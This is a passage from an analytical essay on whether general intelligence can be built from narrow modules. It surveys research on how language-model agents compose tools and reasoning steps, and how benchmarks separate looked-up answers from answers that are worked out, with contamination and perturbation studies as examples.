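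Another proposal on the forum was to add a supervisor that arbitrates between modules. During the argument over Karnofsky's comparison with Google Maps, someone suggested a similar design, with one program to choose which tools to call and another to choose which answers to show. The routine that counts the squares on a Rubik's Cube is such a supervisor, and it works perfectly because there are only two cases. A supervisor for a thousand modules could learn from examples which requests belong to which module. But if a request belongs to none of them, the supervisor can only reject it or send it to the wrong module.

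### Could a mind be made of modules?

In the forum dispute, someone objected that human intelligence evolved as modules were haphazardly added to the brain of a fish. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, defended a similar picture of the mind in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He proposed that a mind consists of many small processes, none of which is intelligent, because intelligent parts would themselves need explaining. When a child builds a tower, for example, a process he calls Builder sets off another called Add, which sets off processes that find a block, pick it up and put it in place.

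If Minsky is right, nobody can dismiss a collection of modules just because each one is narrow. But in his account, the way a mind's processes are organised changes as it grows. He discusses an experiment by the psychologist Jean Piaget, in which an adult pours water from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one. Five-year-olds tend to say that there is now more water, while older children say that the amount is the same. Minsky suggests that the younger child already has processes for judging height and width, and that the older child has acquired new ones that manage them and can overrule appearances when no water has been added. He credits his colleague Seymour Papert with the principle that acquiring new ways to manage old skills is among the most important steps in mental growth, whereas in Watson, IBM's engineers worked out how to manage the modules.

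Some evolutionary psychologists think the adult mind consists mostly or entirely of specialised modules, a view known as massive modularity. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby compare the mind to a Swiss army knife. Much of their evidence comes from a puzzle devised by Peter Wason. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to check the rule that every card with a D has a 3 on the back? The answer is D and 7, and usually fewer than a quarter of people get it right. If the rule is instead that beer drinkers must be adults, and the cards show a beer, a cola, an age of 25 and an age of 16, about three quarters correctly choose the beer and the 16. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that people have a module for detecting cheats, which the drinking rule activates and the letter rule doesn't.

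Other psychologists explain the results without such a module, for example by how the wording affects what people consider relevant. Even if Cosmides and Tooby are right, the experiment is only limited evidence that stringing programs together is enough. People who fail the card puzzle can usually follow the solution once someone explains it, and can then apply it to other letters and numbers. The modules would also have evolved together over hundreds of millions of years without anyone having to specify them, so a modular brain would show that modules can be enough, but not that people can assemble them by hand.

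The economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar view by a different argument. In his 2011 essay *The Betterness Explosion*, he imagines people who notice that everybody wants things to be better and so look for a general theory of betterness. He thinks the hope of finding one key to intelligence may be similarly misguided. In his view, "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks, and people improve at them by accumulating many tools and a lot of knowledge.

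Charles Spearman found in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. This correlation doesn't settle whether intelligence is one thing or many, even though it seems to count against Hanson. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that many independent abilities could produce the same pattern. Suppose there are a hundred such abilities and each test draws on a random fifty. Two tests will share about 25, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5, although no single ability affects every test.

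Hanson also admired Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat expected Cyc to eventually know enough to learn by reading instead. His team and its successors entered tens of millions of statements, but by most accounts reading never replaced manual entry. This counts against one way of building the collection, but not against Hanson's claim about what intelligence is. Even Lenat intended the hand-built part to lead to a system that could extend itself.

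### Beliefs that can come from anywhere

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that only some parts of the mind are modular. He thought perception and language processing largely are, because they ignore much of what we know. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines have arrowheads that point inwards on one and outwards on the other, and one line looks longer even to a person who has just measured both.

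Fodor thought that deciding what to believe works differently, because any belief might be relevant to any other. Suppose a doctor sees a man with a tremor and learns that he repairs antique barometers. Old barometers contain mercury, and mercury poisoning can cause tremors. The relevant fact comes from the history of scientific instruments, which nobody would have thought to include in a neurology module. Somebody could add it after this case, but the next diagnosis might depend on a fact from another unrelated field.

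A large store of text partly answers this objection. Given the word "barometer", Watson might well find a passage on any subject that mentions mercury. But somebody or something first has to mention barometers. If the patient's notes instead list every hobby, every meal and other details of daily life, the system has to decide what to leave out. Lally and colleagues report that irrelevant details in long questions could weaken Watson's score for the right answer.

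Dennett illustrated both problems in 1984 with a story about robots. The first robot learns that its spare battery is in a room with a bomb. It pulls the battery out on a wagon and doesn't consider that the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions, but the bomb goes off just after it has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it is still listing the thousands it has decided to ignore when its bomb explodes.

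Fodor made a further argument in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). If the mind has a module for detecting cheats, something must first recognise that a situation is an exchange in which someone could cheat. Whatever does this has to examine situations of every kind, so it must be less specialised than the module. If it is itself a collection of modules, something else has to direct situations to them. The forum's supervisor has the same problem, because it has to interpret requests about mortgages and moles well enough to tell them apart.

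The argument is less conclusive than Fodor suggests, because sorting problems can be much easier than solving them. A receptionist can send patients to the right clinic without being able to treat any of them, and a program may need only a few words to recognise a question about mortgages. The faint passenger's remark is harder to sort, because it concerns both health and driving, and the right response depends on the bridge. People don't fully meet Fodor's standard either. Doctors also miss facts like the barometer, and a machine that found the relevant fact about as often as a good doctor would be impressive enough. Still, a general intelligence has to make some of these connections without anyone having prepared them, which a fixed pipeline can't do.

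### Services that build services

The most developed case for a collection of programs is *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report by Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which sets out a model he calls Comprehensive AI Services. People usually build AI systems to do specific tasks within a limited time and budget, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and Drexler expects this to continue as the systems improve. Developing AI also consists of such tasks, including collecting data, choosing a design, and training and testing the result. Once services can do these, they can produce further services. Drexler argues that together they could do whatever a single general agent could, without anyone having to build the agent. He thinks people would have less reason to build one than is often supposed, though he doesn't deny that somebody could.

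Suppose a hospital wants a program that reassigns ambulances during floods. Under Watson's arrangement, a team of engineers would spend months or years building it. Under Drexler's, the hospital would describe the task to a development service, which would gather records of past floods, then train, test and deliver the program. If a quiz show host invented a new game, the same service could in principle write a module for it during the show.

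Companies are perhaps the best evidence that specialists can achieve a great deal together, since few employees could do most of their colleagues' jobs. But companies also depend on employees who notice when nobody is responsible for a task. If two hospital departments each assume the other will order blood, a nurse who notices can call them both. Someone who replaced every department with a specialised program would have to ensure that some program noticed such gaps, which is much harder to specify than ordering blood.

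The technology has also developed somewhat differently from what the idea of specialised services might have suggested. By 2026 a single language model can translate, summarise and write programs, which companies once used separate systems to do. A model trained on many tasks can apply what it learned from one to another, while separate modules can't share knowledge unless somebody connects them. This doesn't refute Drexler, because a company can offer one model as many services, and a service can have broad knowledge but a limited task. But it weakens the idea that breadth has to come from a growing number of separate programs.

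Drexler's proposal also differs from Watson in who builds the system. People can assemble a pipeline that matches experts at a demanding job if they can specify the inputs and outputs and collect enough examples with known answers. When the job changes in a way they didn't allow for, engineers have to rework the pipeline. In Drexler's model, the development service can do this instead, provided it can find out what the hospital needs, obtain the examples and recognise a bad result. If the hospital's staff must do those things, the service saves them the programming, but they still have to prepare the problem for the machine.

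## What changes when a system chooses or writes its own programs?

IBM's engineers wrote Watson's modules and fixed their order, while Drexler's development service would write whatever program a hospital asked for. In systems between these two, people supply the programs, but the system decides which ones to run, or in what order. These arrangements differ in how much they can do with the same request, such as one from two people in Leeds who want to spend three nights in Lisbon in May for no more than £700 altogether.

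### One trip, four degrees of composition

Suppose a fixed pipeline finds the cheapest flights, then the cheapest room for those dates, and then adds up the bill. The cheapest flights leave on a Saturday and cost the couple £240. Lisbon has a festival that weekend, so the cheapest room costs £160 a night, the total comes to £720, and the pipeline reports that the trip is impossible. If they left on Tuesday, the flights would cost £280 and the room £120 a night, for a total of £640. The pipeline misses this option because its makers had it choose the flights before checking room prices.

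A tool picker reads the request and runs one program from a list, which might contain a flight finder, a hotel finder, a currency converter and a package-holiday finder. Here it picks the package-holiday finder, and if a travel company sells a suitable package for £690, the couple can go. The tool picker can also convert £700 to euros, which the pipeline can't. But if no package fits, it fails, because no other tool on the list can solve the problem alone.

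A planner can use several tools in an order that nobody wrote down. After arriving at a price of £720, it can look up room prices for other dates, find that rooms are cheaper on Tuesday, and go back to the flight finder.

Now one of the travellers mentions that she has a bad knee and can't manage Lisbon's many steep streets. None of the tools deals with slopes. A tool writer can download a street map with heights and write a short program that divides each street's climb by its length. A street that rises 12 metres over 80 metres has a slope of 15 per cent. If the program rules out anything above 6 per cent, the system can reject the £120 room and choose one near the river for £135, which brings the total to £685.

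| Degree | What people supply | What the system decides |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | Tools and their order | Nothing about the method |
| Tool picker | A list of tools | Which one to run |
| Planner | A set of tools | Which to run, in what order and how often |
| Tool writer | A programming language and some starting tools | All of that, and which new tools to write |

Most of today's planners and tool writers are what engineers call agents, language models that repeatedly call a tool, read the result and choose the next step. Many write their plans as code, so the last two degrees overlap. A classic search engine is at best one of the tools such an agent calls.

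### Any program, but at what cost?

A planner whose tools only look up prices can't calculate a slope, whatever order it uses them in. A system that can write its own tools doesn't have this limit. In 1936 Turing described a machine that could do the work of any other computing machine when given a description of that machine. Ordinary programming languages have the same power because they let a programmer store values, repeat steps and make the next step depend on a test. These operations are enough to write an interpreter, a program that reads another computer's instructions and carries them out one by one. Given enough time and memory, a system that writes programs can in principle express any procedure that any computer could carry out.

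A system that writes its own programs still has to find one that works. If the slope program is 300 characters long and each character is one of 64, there are about 10⁵⁴² possible texts, and almost none of them work. Levin's procedure would eventually reach a working program, but far too late for a holiday in May. A language model has a much better chance because it has learned from people's code what usually comes next.

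If one in twenty of the model's attempts works, it will need twenty attempts on average. These may take only a few minutes, provided there is a way to recognise the one that works. The slope program is easy to check by running it on a street with a known slope. But nobody can write such a check for picking a hotel that the couple will remember fondly, so after twenty attempts there would be no way to tell which hotel was right. The open question about a tool writer is therefore how often it finds the right program with reasonable effort, which depends partly on how it can check its attempts.

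### Knowing the steps and combining them

A system that builds its own plans has to combine steps it can already do, and language models have been surprisingly unreliable at this. In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues asked the GPT-3 family of models questions that needed two facts, such as the telephone calling code of the country where Frida Kahlo was born. They also asked for each fact separately. When a model knew both facts, it still got around 40 per cent of the combined questions wrong. This share, called the compositionality gap, stayed about the same as the models got bigger, because larger models knew more facts but were no better at combining them. The gap narrowed when the model first wrote down and answered a follow-up question. Accuracy rose further when a search engine answered the follow-up questions, a small example of a system using retrieval as a tool.

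The gap is smaller now but hasn't closed. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested newer models on two-step tasks like finding the birth year of a book's author. GPT-4o failed in 49 per cent of the cases where it could do both steps separately. o4-mini, a model of similar age that reasons in writing before it answers, failed in 18 per cent of such cases. They also looked inside a small model for signs of the intermediate result. When it translated the opposite of "bogus" into Spanish, they found signs of "authentic" before it reached "auténtico". When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they usually found no sign of the director, and the model seemed to go straight from film to year. It could answer correctly with or without signs of the intermediate result.

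Longer calculations give errors more chances to creep in. If a calculation has n steps, each correct with probability p, and any error spoils the answer, the chance of getting it right is

$$P = p^{n}$$

A system that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time will complete thirty steps without error 55 per cent of the time, and a hundred steps 13 per cent of the time. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT got 55 per cent of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and GPT-4 got 59 per cent. They also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect at problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed at larger ones, even when the training examples included the working. In contrast, someone who has learned Levesque's column method for adding can use it on longer numbers without further lessons.

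Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations they had seen. Some parts of an answer don't need the whole method. For example, the last digit of 347 × 286 depends only on the 7 and the 6. They also argued that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, might have a built-in limit on such calculations. That was a reasonable reading of the models of 2023, but the limit matters less for an agent that can write a one-line program to do the multiplication.

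More recent experiments suggest that much depends on training. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) first checked that small models reliably knew the relevant dates, then asked questions such as whether the telephone or flight came first. Three models knew the individual facts about equally well but failed on 0, 12 and 47 per cent of the two-fact questions. The best model was trained with rewards for correct final answers, and the worst was trained to imitate written reasoning. Each percentage is based on 25 questions or fewer, so the exact values mean little, but the spread is unlikely to be due to chance. Letting models reason step by step cut the failures to between a third and a fifth.

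A stricter test gives the model every intermediate answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, had a strong model break 354 mathematics problems into steps. The six models they tested could solve each step separately but still failed the whole problem in 33 to 48 per cent of cases, depending on the model, even when given a list of the steps and their answers. Removing apparent grading errors lowered this to 24 to 37 per cent. These figures probably overstate how much trouble the models have combining steps, because the researchers had selected problems on which a small model showed this same pattern. They also withheld the final step, since its answer would have given away the solution, so some failures may come from a hard last step instead.

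The same weakness appears in office work. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models written procedures for jobs in finance, logistics and other fields, then set tasks that linked more and more of these jobs. As the workload grew about sixteenfold, the average share of subtasks completed fell from 90 to 47 per cent. On the largest finance tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 86 per cent of the subtasks but didn't finish a single whole task. Occasional errors account for part of this gap, because an agent with a 95 per cent chance of completing each of twenty independent subtasks would complete all twenty only 36 per cent of the time. But agents also gave up early. On the largest tasks, over half of the failed final answers came from agents that had done less than a quarter of the work and used less than half of their permitted tool calls. xAI's Grok 4.6, though,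 finished 52 per cent of the largest tasks.

*Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* describes a robotics pilot in which one new combination went very well. The robot had to put a bookmark and then a pen on an open book.

The 2026 pilot compared a general-purpose agent with two programs trained specifically to control the robot, whose training had included bookmarks on books but never pens on books. The agent succeeded in all ten of its runs, and the trained programs failed in all of theirs. Ten runs of a single task can't show how far this ability extends, and the failures elsewhere don't show that it has a fixed limit. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of such failures, leaves open whether they come from the nature of language models, from their training, or partly from how researchers build the tests.

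### How well do agents plan trips?

TravelPlanner, a test from 2024, uses requests very similar to the Lisbon one. A plan passes only if it meets every applicable constraint, including the budget. An agent based on GPT-4 Turbo produced a passing plan 0.6 per cent of the time.

One remedy was to have another program do the combining. In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (2024), a language model turns the request into code for Z3, a solver that searches for values that meet a set of conditions. The couple's budget becomes the condition that flights plus three nights' accommodation cost no more than £700. Z3 checks flights and hotels together, so it avoids the pipeline's mistake. But people wrote the example steps and code that showed the model how to translate a request.

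People can also improve the harness, the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and repeated calls. On TravelPlanner requests with five or more constraints, *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) reports a pass rate of 2.1 per cent for a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls. It reports 36.8 per cent for a system that divides the planning between several agents in a way its designers worked out in advance.

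*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 agents on 533 solvable trips in an invented world of flights, hotels, attractions and hire cars. The best agent, which used GPT-5.6, produced a fully workable plan for 46.2 per cent of the trips, and the median agent did so for 6.6 per cent. The GPT-5.6 agent met travellers' unstated needs only 46.3 per cent of the time. For instance, a request might mention elderly travellers without listing the facilities they would want. The agent met each of the other requirements at least 86.7 per cent of the time.

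This is a harder form of the bad knee problem, because the traveller doesn't state the need. The test isn't entirely fair here, because it scores unstated needs against a fixed list of facilities for each type of traveller. A sensible human travel agent might guess a different list, and could also ask the traveller what they need.

### Programs that improve against a score

Some systems write their own tools and keep them. Voyager, a 2023 agent based on GPT-4, played the video game Minecraft by writing short programs for tasks such as making a pickaxe. It saved the programs that worked and used them in later ones. It also proposed its own next task, although its makers had supplied the basic commands and the overall aim of discovering as many different things as possible.

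AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improves programs by a kind of artificial selection. People provide a starting program, mark the parts that may change, and write a function that scores the result. Language models propose changes, the system runs and scores each new version, and the models base further proposals on the better versions.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The school method needs 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two grids with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice gives 7 × 7, or 49, for four-by-four grids. Google also reported that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources.

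These are new and useful procedures, and retrieval alone could not have produced them. But people chose the problems and decided what would count as an improvement. The score for the grids is hard to dispute, because anyone can check that a method gives the right product and count its multiplications. The Lisbon trip is harder to score. If the score depends only on the price in pounds, the winning plan may have the couple land at three in the morning and sleep at the airport. Somebody can add penalties for this and for steep streets, but they have to think of these problems first.

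A system can also rewrite itself in this way. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents that modify their own code, and it raised its score on a set of real software repairs from 20 to 50 per cent. Test scores determine which agents it keeps, but people still set the standard for judging them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that some parts of the search process also stay unchanged.

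### Research without a score

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to know what happens when no program can score a system's work. One option is to have conference reviewers judge it. A system called AI Scientist-v2 had already got one of three papers past the acceptance threshold at a workshop. But reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

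Kirgis and colleagues instead found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS but not yet made them public. They gave each paper's central question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and asked members of the original teams to review the result. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, additional computing for experiments, and web access, though it couldn't look up the unpublished findings.

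The system did all the engineering. It reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who gave the researchers a prediction had expected it to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve. But the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

One question was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it was built for. The agent began with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones. It tried six approaches on small or artificial examples and discarded them all within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors, called this "a huge leap". On the other question, the agent had planned 42 hours of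 exploration but settled on a method after five.

Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agent's own reviewing program never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims instead of starting again. Both papers were bad, so a reviewing program that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. The rejections therefore don't establish that models can already judge research better than they can do it, which would let them supply the missing score.

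Two papers are very little evidence. The reviewers had answered the same questions in their own way, and they knew a machine had written the papers. The agent had to produce a paper and couldn't report that it had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. However, a second run on one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, made most of the same mistakes. The team also released the reviews and most of the underlying records for others to check.

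Newer models have had similar trouble. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 passed 46 of 168 runs in *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests whole physics research projects. Experts who read the runs attributed most failures to a lack of rigour, such as checking a result by a method that already assumes it, and relatively few to missing knowledge or faulty execution. *EmbodiedLab* (2026) tests agents that have to act to find something out. Six of its seven agents did worse on advanced experiments than on basic ones, and four failed every advanced one. The exception was Opus 5.5, which succeeded on 50 per cent of the advanced experiments and 39 per cent of the basic ones, but it succeeded on only 30 per cent of the tasks that also required it to decide what to try, how often, and when to stop.

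### Is general intelligence the ability to build narrow tools?

Torres Montoya (2018), in *A New Framework for Machine Intelligence*, suggests that general intelligence is the algorithm that discovers and builds narrow solutions. He compares two systems. One recognises which environment it is in and looks up the best solution, which somebody has stored for it. The other has no stored solutions, so it generates candidates and compares how well they work. The first performs better, but he calls only the second intelligent.

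This view is appealing because it explains why the programmers who solved the Rubik's Cube seem more intelligent than their program, even though the program is far better at the cube. It also explains why general intelligence can be worth having when a specialised program beats it at every familiar task. The Gradient's *Strong AI Requires Autonomous Building of Composable Models* argues that nobody can program in everything a system will need, because situations combine a nearly unlimited number of parts. For example, the first person to tie a rock to a stick made a hammer, which nobody had planned for.

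But building narrow solutions can't be enough for intelligence, since Levin's procedure and natural selection both do it, though they use enormous resources. Torres Montoya accepts natural selection as a case of intelligence, but most people would probably disagree, so the definition needs a condition about resource use.

The view also needs an account of how a system notices that a tool is missing. Many of the experiments in Kirgis and colleagues' study were too small to support a conclusion. Statisticians have a standard calculation for how many observations an experiment needs, and an agent that can repair crashing machines could almost certainly have programmed it in minutes. The difficulty was recognising that the calculation was needed. A defender could reply that the system could build another tool to recognise this, but Fodor's objection to the cheat-detecting module applies here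 too, because something would have to recognise the need for the new tool.

The view seems close to right if "as needed" means that the system itself identifies the need, builds something suitable without using excessive resources, and can tell whether it works. AlphaEvolve is very good at the building but relies on people for the other two tasks. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study attempted all three, but were bad at identifying the need and at telling whether what they had built worked.

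Torres Montoya thought a trained neural network was not intelligent, because it only turns inputs into outputs using decisions fixed during training. But if the same network runs in a loop that writes, runs and revises programs, the whole system fits his definition of intelligence. Even then, the system may be doing less than it appears to. A model that produces the slope program for Lisbon in ten seconds might have worked it out, or it might be repeating one of the many similar exercises that programming students have posted on the web.

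## Which tests tell looking up an answer from working it out?

A tester could find out whether a model worked out the slope program or repeated one by asking for a program that isn't on the web. But it is hard to confirm that a program isn't there, because a model learns from a large part of the web and nobody can read all of it. Researchers have instead written questions that simple retrieval gets wrong, changed familiar problems, traced answers back to training documents, and set problems that nobody had solved.

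### Questions that retrieval gets wrong

Hector Levesque, who devised the books for adding twenty numbers, also proposed a test of this kind around 2010. A program reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large" and has to decide what is too large. If "large" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Levesque called such a pair of sentences a Winograd schema, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who used one in his 1972 thesis. Testers pick one sentence from each pair at random, so a rule such as "choose the nearer noun" is right only half the time.

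Levesque also excluded pairs that a program could solve by counting which words occur together. For example, he rejected a sentence in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear in the same text.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that no program did much better than guessing at a contest in 2016. By November 2019, a system based on a language model got 90.1 per cent of a standard set of 273 questions right. Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom developed the challenge with Levesque, conclude that solving such questions doesn't show common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned one of them in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one type of sentence.

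Still, the high score should rule out simple counting if the questions meet Levesque's conditions. But a language model learns far subtler regularities than which pairs of words share a sentence. Levesque's rule didn't specify how subtle an acceptable regularity had to be, or which texts to count in.

Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, replaced the rule with two actual programs. They collected 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from tests for children aged about 8 to 13. The first program joined the question to each possible answer, sent the result to a search engine with some 50 billion words of web text, and chose the answer whose best matching sentence scored highest. The second chose the answer whose words were most strongly associated with the words of the question. It measured the association between two words or phrases, x and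 y, by their pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{association} = \log \frac{P_{\text{together}}}{P_x \times P_y}$$

The top of the fraction is the probability of finding both in the same ten-word stretch of text. The bottom is the product of their separate probabilities, which is the chance of finding them together if they were unrelated. Suppose "barometer" occurs in one stretch in 100,000 and "pressure" in one in 1,000. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in one stretch in 100 million. If they actually appear together in one in 200,000, that is 500 times as often, and the score is log₁₀(500), or about 2.7.

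Both programs can work out which property of air a barometer measures, but they fail when asked which property of a mineral people can determine just by looking at it. The answer is lustre, but "mineral" is more strongly associated with "hardness", and the web text contained no sentence like "you can determine lustre by looking".

Clark and colleagues called the whole collection the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) and put the 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong into a separate hard set. (Chollet's puzzles, also called ARC, are unrelated.) None of the neural networks they tried did significantly better than guessing on the hard set. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 96.3 per cent on it.

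One retrieval program may answer a question that another cannot. Clark and colleagues estimated from a sample that a smaller collection of 14 million science sentences mentions knowledge relevant to 95 per cent of the hard questions. Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, also found that simple retrieval returned irrelevant sentences even though the collection often contained enough text to support the answer, which a better retrieval program might have found.

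David Rein and colleagues used people with web access to screen the questions for GPQA, a test from 2023. Specialists wrote 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other experts in the same field got 65 per cent right. Skilled people from other fields could use the web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question, but they got 34 per cent right, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that experts could answer and most non-experts couldn't. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 96 per cent on it.

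A classic search engine is not enough to get such a score, since skilled people using search engines did little better than chance. But by then the questions had been online for almost three years, so a model could have learned some of the answers from copies of the test or discussions of it.

### Has the system already seen the test?

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data or in what it can look up during the test. The most direct check is to search the training data for long runs of words from the test, as OpenAI did for GPT-3 with runs of up to thirteen words. Such a search misses questions that somebody has translated or reworded. If a web page retells the trophy story with a violin and its case, the search will find nothing, although the reasoning is on the page. Outsiders usually can't run the search, because companies seldom publish their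 training data.

Some test makers put an unusual string of characters in their files so that developers can find the files and leave them out of the training data. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on one of those files. The string doesn't help when somebody copies a question to a forum without it.

Comparing a model's results on older and newer problems can also reveal contamination. In March 2023, the programmer Horace He tested GPT-4 on easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. It solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. The recent problems may have been somewhat harder, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

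A more expensive option is to write a new test in the style of the old one and keep it private. Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 with about a thousand school mathematics questions. Some families of models scored several points lower on the new questions than on the public test, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both.

An agent with web access can find a test's answers online even if they were not in its training data. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests, studied this in 2025 with search agents made by Perplexity. For about 3 per cent of the questions on three tests, including GPQA, the agents came across copies of the test with answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data. When the team blocked the site, the agents' accuracy on those questions fell by about 15 per cent.

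Three per cent is a small share, and an agent that finds an answer online is doing what its makers intended. But its score then measures retrieval, and anyone who sees only the score can't tell that it does. Blocking one site only partly solves this because other sites may hold the same file.

### Familiar problems with something changed

Testers can get evidence of whether a model looked up an answer or worked it out, even without seeing its training data, by changing a problem so that the method stays the same but the answer doesn't. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this with eleven tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. In one, models had to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where carrying starts at nine instead of ten. For 35 + 48, the right-hand column comes to thirteen, which is one nine and four left over. That gives a 4 with 1 to carry, and the sum is 84 instead of 83. Someone with Levesque's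 pamphlet would need a new table of single-digit sums but could keep the instructions.

| How GPT-4 answered | Base 10 | Base 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight away | 100% | 23.4% |
| Step by step | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Step by step, after 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88.4% |

GPT-4 could give the next whole number in base 9 about 90 per cent of the time, so misunderstanding the instructions explains only a small part of the drop. Familiarity with a base evidently helped a great deal. When GPT-4 answered straight away, it got 82.3 per cent right in base 8, which is common in computing, even though base 9 is closer to base 10.

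A system that had only stored base-10 sums couldn't have reached 88 per cent in base 9 after sixteen examples. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum, and that the models did some of each. They concede that the altered tasks may be slightly harder in themselves. People would also make mistakes in base 9 if they had to hurry, though Wu and colleagues hypothesise that they would manage given enough time.

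Changing only the names and numbers in a question is a gentler test. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, replaced the names and numbers with blanks, and filled in each question fifty different ways. In a separate version, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
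|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |

Stored answers are useless once the numbers change, unless somebody has already prepared an answer for every variation, as in Block's machine. The second column is therefore good evidence that these models didn't depend on remembered answers.

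It doesn't show that they had memorised none. Suppose a model has memorised a share m of the original answers and can solve a share s of the questions without help. If the two are unrelated, it will score m + (1 − m)s on the originals and s on the altered versions, so its score will drop by

$$m(1-s)$$

A model that can solve 90 per cent of the questions and has memorised 20 per cent of the answers loses only two points when the memorised answers no longer help. A model that can solve only half the questions and has memorised just as many answers loses ten. A small drop therefore means the model could manage without memorised answers, whether or not it had any.

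Mirzadeh and colleagues report that 21 of the 25 models they tested scored higher on the original questions than on a typical altered set. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because all 25 models answered the same hundred original questions. If those happen to be slightly easier than the altered ones, most models will show a drop. Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued in 2025 that the proper statistical test finds no significant difference. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that this result depends on assumptions they don't share.

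The drop in the last column is far too big to be due to chance. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models imitate steps from their training data, where the numbers in a question are usually needed to answer it.

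They may well be right about the cause, but the error isn't one of looking up an answer. The model did every sum correctly but included a subtraction it should have left out. Some schoolchildren would probably do the same, because they have also learned that a teacher who mentions five small kiwis expects them to use the number. The irrelevant clause tests whether a system can choose the right method, which is a different ability from carrying it out.

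Models that reason in writing before they answer have done better on altered problems. The irrelevant clause lowered GPT-4o's score by about 32 points compared with the version that only changed names and numbers, and o1-preview's by about 15. When Mirzadeh and colleagues added two relevant clauses, o1-preview still got 94 per cent of the problems right.

Planning puzzles show a similar change. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues asked models to plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks. They then disguised the puzzles by replacing the action names with unrelated words such as "attack" and "feast". An ordinary planning program solves both versions equally well because it doesn't use the meanings of the names. GPT-4 solved about 35 per cent of the plain puzzles and almost none of the disguised ones. In 2024 o1-preview solved 98 per cent of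 the plain puzzles and 53 per cent of the disguised ones.

In 2025 Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as a leading planning program. Disguising the names in the problems still lowered GPT-5's score, but by less than in studies of other models over the previous two years.

### Which documents did the answer depend on?

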